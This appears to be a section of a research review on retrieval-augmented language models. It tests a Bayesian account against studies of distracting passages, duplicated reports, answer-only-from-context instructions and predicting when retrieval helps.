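Retrieval raised the probability of the right answer more for smaller and less-trained models on seven of nine benchmarks, as the account predicts. However, it improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions more for larger and better-trained models.

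Both results can be true at once. Suppose a passage raises a small model's probability for the right answer from 0.01 to 0.04 and for a wrong one from 0.02 to 0.08. The right answer is now four times as probable as before, but the model still chooses the wrong one. In a larger model, the passage might raise the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.30 and leave the wrong one at 0.25. The right answer is then only 1.5 times as probable as before, but the model switches to it from the wrong one.

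The Bayesian account concerns probabilities, so the likelihood result tests it more directly, and that result supports the prediction. The accuracy result suggests that larger models are better at using a passage to separate close alternatives. The 2021 theory cannot explain this difference because it assumes an exact fit.

Singh and colleagues also let some models retrieve documents from their own training data. This produced 72% to 92% of the gain from retrieving unseen documents. A document's presence in the training data is therefore a poor sign that a model has learned its contents.

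Retrieved passages sometimes make a knowledgeable model worse. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a phone app that answers medical questions for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, using passages from 87 guideline documents. Ren also tested models too large to run on a phone. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark that grades answers against doctors' criteria, passages lowered the score by 0.01 for a model with 4 billion weights and by 0.10 for one with 33 billion. The 0.10 drop is large, because the best models of around 30 billion weights scored only about 0.26 without passages.

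The account predicts a small benefit for the larger model, but not a loss. Better retrieval did not help the app's small model either. On 312 clinical cases from Kenya, a new retriever raised the share of useful passages from 27% to 40%, but the answers still included about 12.5% of the key facts. After Ren rewrote the instructions to discourage evasive answers, the model gave 32.8% of the key facts without passages and 27.9% with them.

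Two questions about the same pregnant patient suggest a possible cause. One said she had "severe nausea", and the other used the medical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum". For the first, the system retrieved a treatment section that named several drugs, and its answer named them too. For the second, it retrieved a definition, a student exercise and a general section that mentioned "an antiemetic" (an anti-nausea drug), and its answer recommended an antiemetic without naming one.

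Vague passages could be evidence that the document is vague, and a model that predicts such a document well would write a vague answer even if it could name the drugs. The passages are not evidence against any particular drug, so inference about the facts gives no reason to leave the names out.

### Off-topic and distracting passages

Yeh and Li tested how irrelevant passages affect answers. They used GPT-5 to identify "distracting" passages, which resemble the question but do not support the right answer. For the question of who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967, the distracting passage mentions the festival and the year but not Jimi Hendrix, the right answer. They took "random" passages from the search results for other questions.

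The base version of Gemma3-27B, which has had no training to follow instructions, gave these results on known questions with one passage:

| Dataset | Correct: relevant | Correct: distracting | Correct: random | Wrong: distracting | Wrong: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 92.4% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 15.8% | 6.8% |
| Natural Questions | 81.9% | 65.7% | 66.5% | 25.5% | 12.2% |
| PopQA | 92.4% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 48.1% | 24.2% |
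| StrategyQA | 74.5% | 62.0% | 65.6% | 27.6% | 20.9% |

In the remaining cases, the model gave no answer. Distracting passages caused more wrong answers than random ones on every dataset, as the account predicts. Random passages were nearly harmless on TriviaQA, but accuracy on PopQA was about 21 points lower with them than with relevant ones. Off-topic passages are clearly not always neutral, but this does not refute the account, because a random passage can still suggest the wrong kind of document.

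Irrelevant passages did much less damage when a relevant one was also present. The instruction-tuned Gemma answered 90.4% of known TriviaQA questions correctly with one relevant passage, 87.7% when three random passages were added, and 82.6% when three distracting ones were added instead. These results are close to what the account predicts.

Without a relevant passage, the same instruction-tuned model behaved very differently from the base model. It correctly answered 8.5% of known TriviaQA questions when given a distracting passage and 1.7% when given a random one. With random passages, it declined to answer 97.6% of the time, while instruction-tuned versions of Llama4 and Qwen3-Next correctly answered 38.8% and 33.9% of their known questions.

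Yeh and Li also examined the models' internal states just before the answer. In the instruction-tuned models, random passages moved these states furthest from where they were without passages, and larger shifts were associated with more refusals. The base models showed almost no such shift. Random passages thus seem to affect whether the tuned models answer more than which answer they give.

### Copies and independent reports

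Xu and colleagues' independence approximation counts a copied passage as fresh evidence, whereas an exact Bayesian predictor would count only what each report adds.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measured how much models discount related reports. The prompts described a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that each issued three reports. Every report had a 65% chance of being right. The dependence between reports from the same source ranged from 0, for independent reports, to 1, for reports that always agreed. The prompts stated all the relevant probabilities, so the correct posterior was known for each of the 2,976 cases.

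The table shows how much three agreeing reports from one source should count, measured in independent reports, and how much they counted for Claude Haiku 5.5:

| Dependence | Correct weight | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

When the three reports were fully dependent, and so worth only one report, Qwen2.5-32B weighted them as 3.4 reports and Gemma-3-27B as 5.5. One report should multiply the odds by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, but Gemma multiplied them by about 30. GPT-6 Luna often repeated the prior and gave the reports too little weight at intermediate levels of dependence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were each within 0.001 of the exact posterior in all but one or two cases.

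The strongest models can therefore discount copies correctly when they know how the reports depend on each other. But this tests explicit calculation as much as implicit inference, because Opus and Sol could reason before answering and Haiku could write out its working. When Haiku was told not to show its reasoning in a follow-up, its average reply fell from 189 tokens to 15, and its nearly exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

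News reports do not come with such probabilities. Metales and colleagues gave four models reports of 80 false claims about invented people, and in some prompts added a note that the reports were all reprints of one wire story. The models accepted these shares of the claims:

| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies from one outlet | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
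| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 0% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 62% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 61% | 0% |

Three copies of a report from different outlets persuaded Llama and phi4 far more than one report did, and a note saying that the copies came from a single source made no significant difference. Ten copies persuaded both models less than three did, so the models were not simply adding up evidence. A Bayesian judge might suspect that so much repetition came from a single source, but this is unlikely to explain the drop, since both models ignored the note that said so.

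Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but seems to have overcorrected. If three copies amount to one report, acceptance should have returned to about 64%, but it fell to zero. The forced choice between "true" and "false" explains much of this. When "unsure" was also an option, Pro accepted only 11% of claims after one report and answered "unsure" for the rest. With the note, it answered "unsure" for every claim, so the gap was 11 percentage points instead of about 64.

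Repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Schuster and colleagues in which repeating a claim reversed the preference for credible sources across 13 open models.

When passages conflict, models may give less weight to additional passages that support one side. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models first saw one document on each side of a question and then more documents on one side. They needed more evidence to change their answers than when they started with no documents. If evidence added up, the first two documents would cancel out and the same number of extra documents would be enough. The paper concludes that models partly discount redundant evidence, but a Bayesian learner could also take the conflict as a sign that the documents are unreliable.

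### An instruction to use only the passages

The refusals in Yeh and Li's experiment are hard to interpret, because the paper prints its prompts for judging answers and classifying passages but not the prompt for answering. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, found the same behaviour under a known instruction. Llama 3.1 8B had to answer only from the context and otherwise reply "Not enough information". The test used 37 different questions about well-known subjects, with 147 runs per condition:

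| Context | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| No passages | 83.7% | 0% |
| Three off-topic passages | 0% | 100% |

The model did about six points better without passages, but this was not a matched comparison because, with no passages to rely on, it had to be told to use its own knowledge. With passages, it declined to answer 12.2% of the time. If it had answered half of those questions correctly from memory, the gap would have disappeared. The model also failed to answer eight questions when given passages, though it could answer them without, because the search had missed the relevant text.

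The Bayesian account could explain the complete failure with off-topic passages, even though irrelevant passages should leave the prior intact and the model had clearly learned most of the answers. The account describes how a model predicts text, and the likely continuation need not match the answer the model learned. A strict instruction followed by passages and a question resembles a reading exercise, where "Not enough information" is the right continuation if the passages do not cover the question, even if the writer knows the answer. If the instruction makes the reading-exercise concept nearly certain, what the model learned about the subject should have almost no effect on its reply.

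Alternatively, instruction training may have taught the model a fixed rule for such prompts, with no weighing of memory against passages. The model gave no correct answers in 147 runs, but this doesn't rule out weighing, because Fasolino sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which raises each token's probability to the tenth power before rescaling. If a refusal had a probability of 0.7 and the remembered answer 0.3, the odds of a refusal would grow from about 2 to 1 to nearly 4,800 to 1. The remembered answer could therefore have had substantial probability without ever appearing.

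Measuring the model's answer probabilities directly would be more informative. If the model averages over two concepts, a reading exercise and ordinary question answering, the remembered answer should keep some probability, and it should keep more when the model is confident in that answer without the passage. If the model instead follows a fixed rule, that probability should stay near zero however well the model knows the answer. Weakening the instruction gradually would also show how much it affects the probabilities.

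In a parallel case, Shao and colleagues told models in some prompts to count only the earliest report from each source, even when all the reports were independent. Opus and Sol calculated the correct posterior almost perfectly without this instruction, but they followed it in all 744 cases with independent reports. Following it raised their mean squared distance from the correct posterior from nearly zero to 0.044.

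Most plausibly, an instruction helps determine the task, and weighing memory against passages is only one possible task. This is compatible with the latent-concept account, but also with ordinary instruction following. The latent-concept account gives no independent estimate of how strongly an instruction should count, so it could fit almost any refusal rate after the fact. Fasolino's results neither support nor refute the account, but they limit its predictions about prior knowledge to prompts that allow the model to use that knowledge.

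### Predicting the benefit in advance

If the account is right, the benefit of retrieval depends on both what the model knows and what the passages add. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) tested how well different kinds of information predict this benefit. The study used Falcon-3 10B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 3,600 test questions from each of three datasets. It measured the benefit as the logarithm of the ratio of answer quality with passages to answer quality without them.

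| Information available to the predictor | Correlation with the actual benefit |
|---|---|
| Question and word statistics for the collection | about 0 to 0.1 |
| Retrieval scores | about 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Text of the question and passages | 0.12 to 0.50 |
| Model's internal states before it answers | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Both finished answers, with the question and passages | 0.45 to 0.89 |

The benefit of retrieval was almost unpredictable from measures computed before retrieval. Those measures captured how rare or distinctive the question's words were and contained no information about the model's prior knowledge, so their poor performance is not evidence against the Bayesian account. The predictor based on internal states ran the model on the question with and without the passages, so it could use both prior knowledge and new evidence. Its better performance fits the Bayesian account, but most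 other theories would also predict it.

A simpler predictor was how much the passages reduced the model's uncertainty while it generated an answer. Its correlation with the benefit was between 0.35 and 0.55 in most settings, but close to zero for Llama on two datasets under one of the three quality measures. So a passage that makes a model more certain often improves the answer, but not reliably.

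Even good predictions of when passages would help improved answers only modestly. With Falcon and word-based retrieval, always using passages gave an average quality of 0.477 on Natural Questions, as judged by GPT-4o. Using them only when the model's internal states predicted a benefit raised this to 0.501, while a perfect choice for every question would have reached 0.558. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the same method raised quality only from 0.525 to 0.530, while perfect choices would have reached 0.587.

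Even when retrieval finds the right documents, the answer may not reach the model. Bala (2026), in *Recall Is Not Enough*, studied systems that trim retrieved text to fit a tight length limit. On HotpotQA, trimming removed the answer in 27% of the cases where the search had found every necessary document. The model's responses scored 0.20 in those cases, on a word-overlap measure from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 when the answer remained. Checking whether trimming removed the answer requires knowing the answer already, so the check can diagnose failures only after they happen.

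A gate like Biau and Boyer's relies partly on how close the retrieved items are to the query. Ren tested similarity scores for this purpose in the midwifery app. The scores were moderately good at identifying relevant passages, ranking a relevant passage above an irrelevant one 72% of the time. But in a test of 300 questions with one small model, they were no better than chance at predicting whether passages would help or hurt an answer. Choosing perfectly whether to use the passages for each question would have raised the share of key facts included in the answers from 29.7% to 35.4%.
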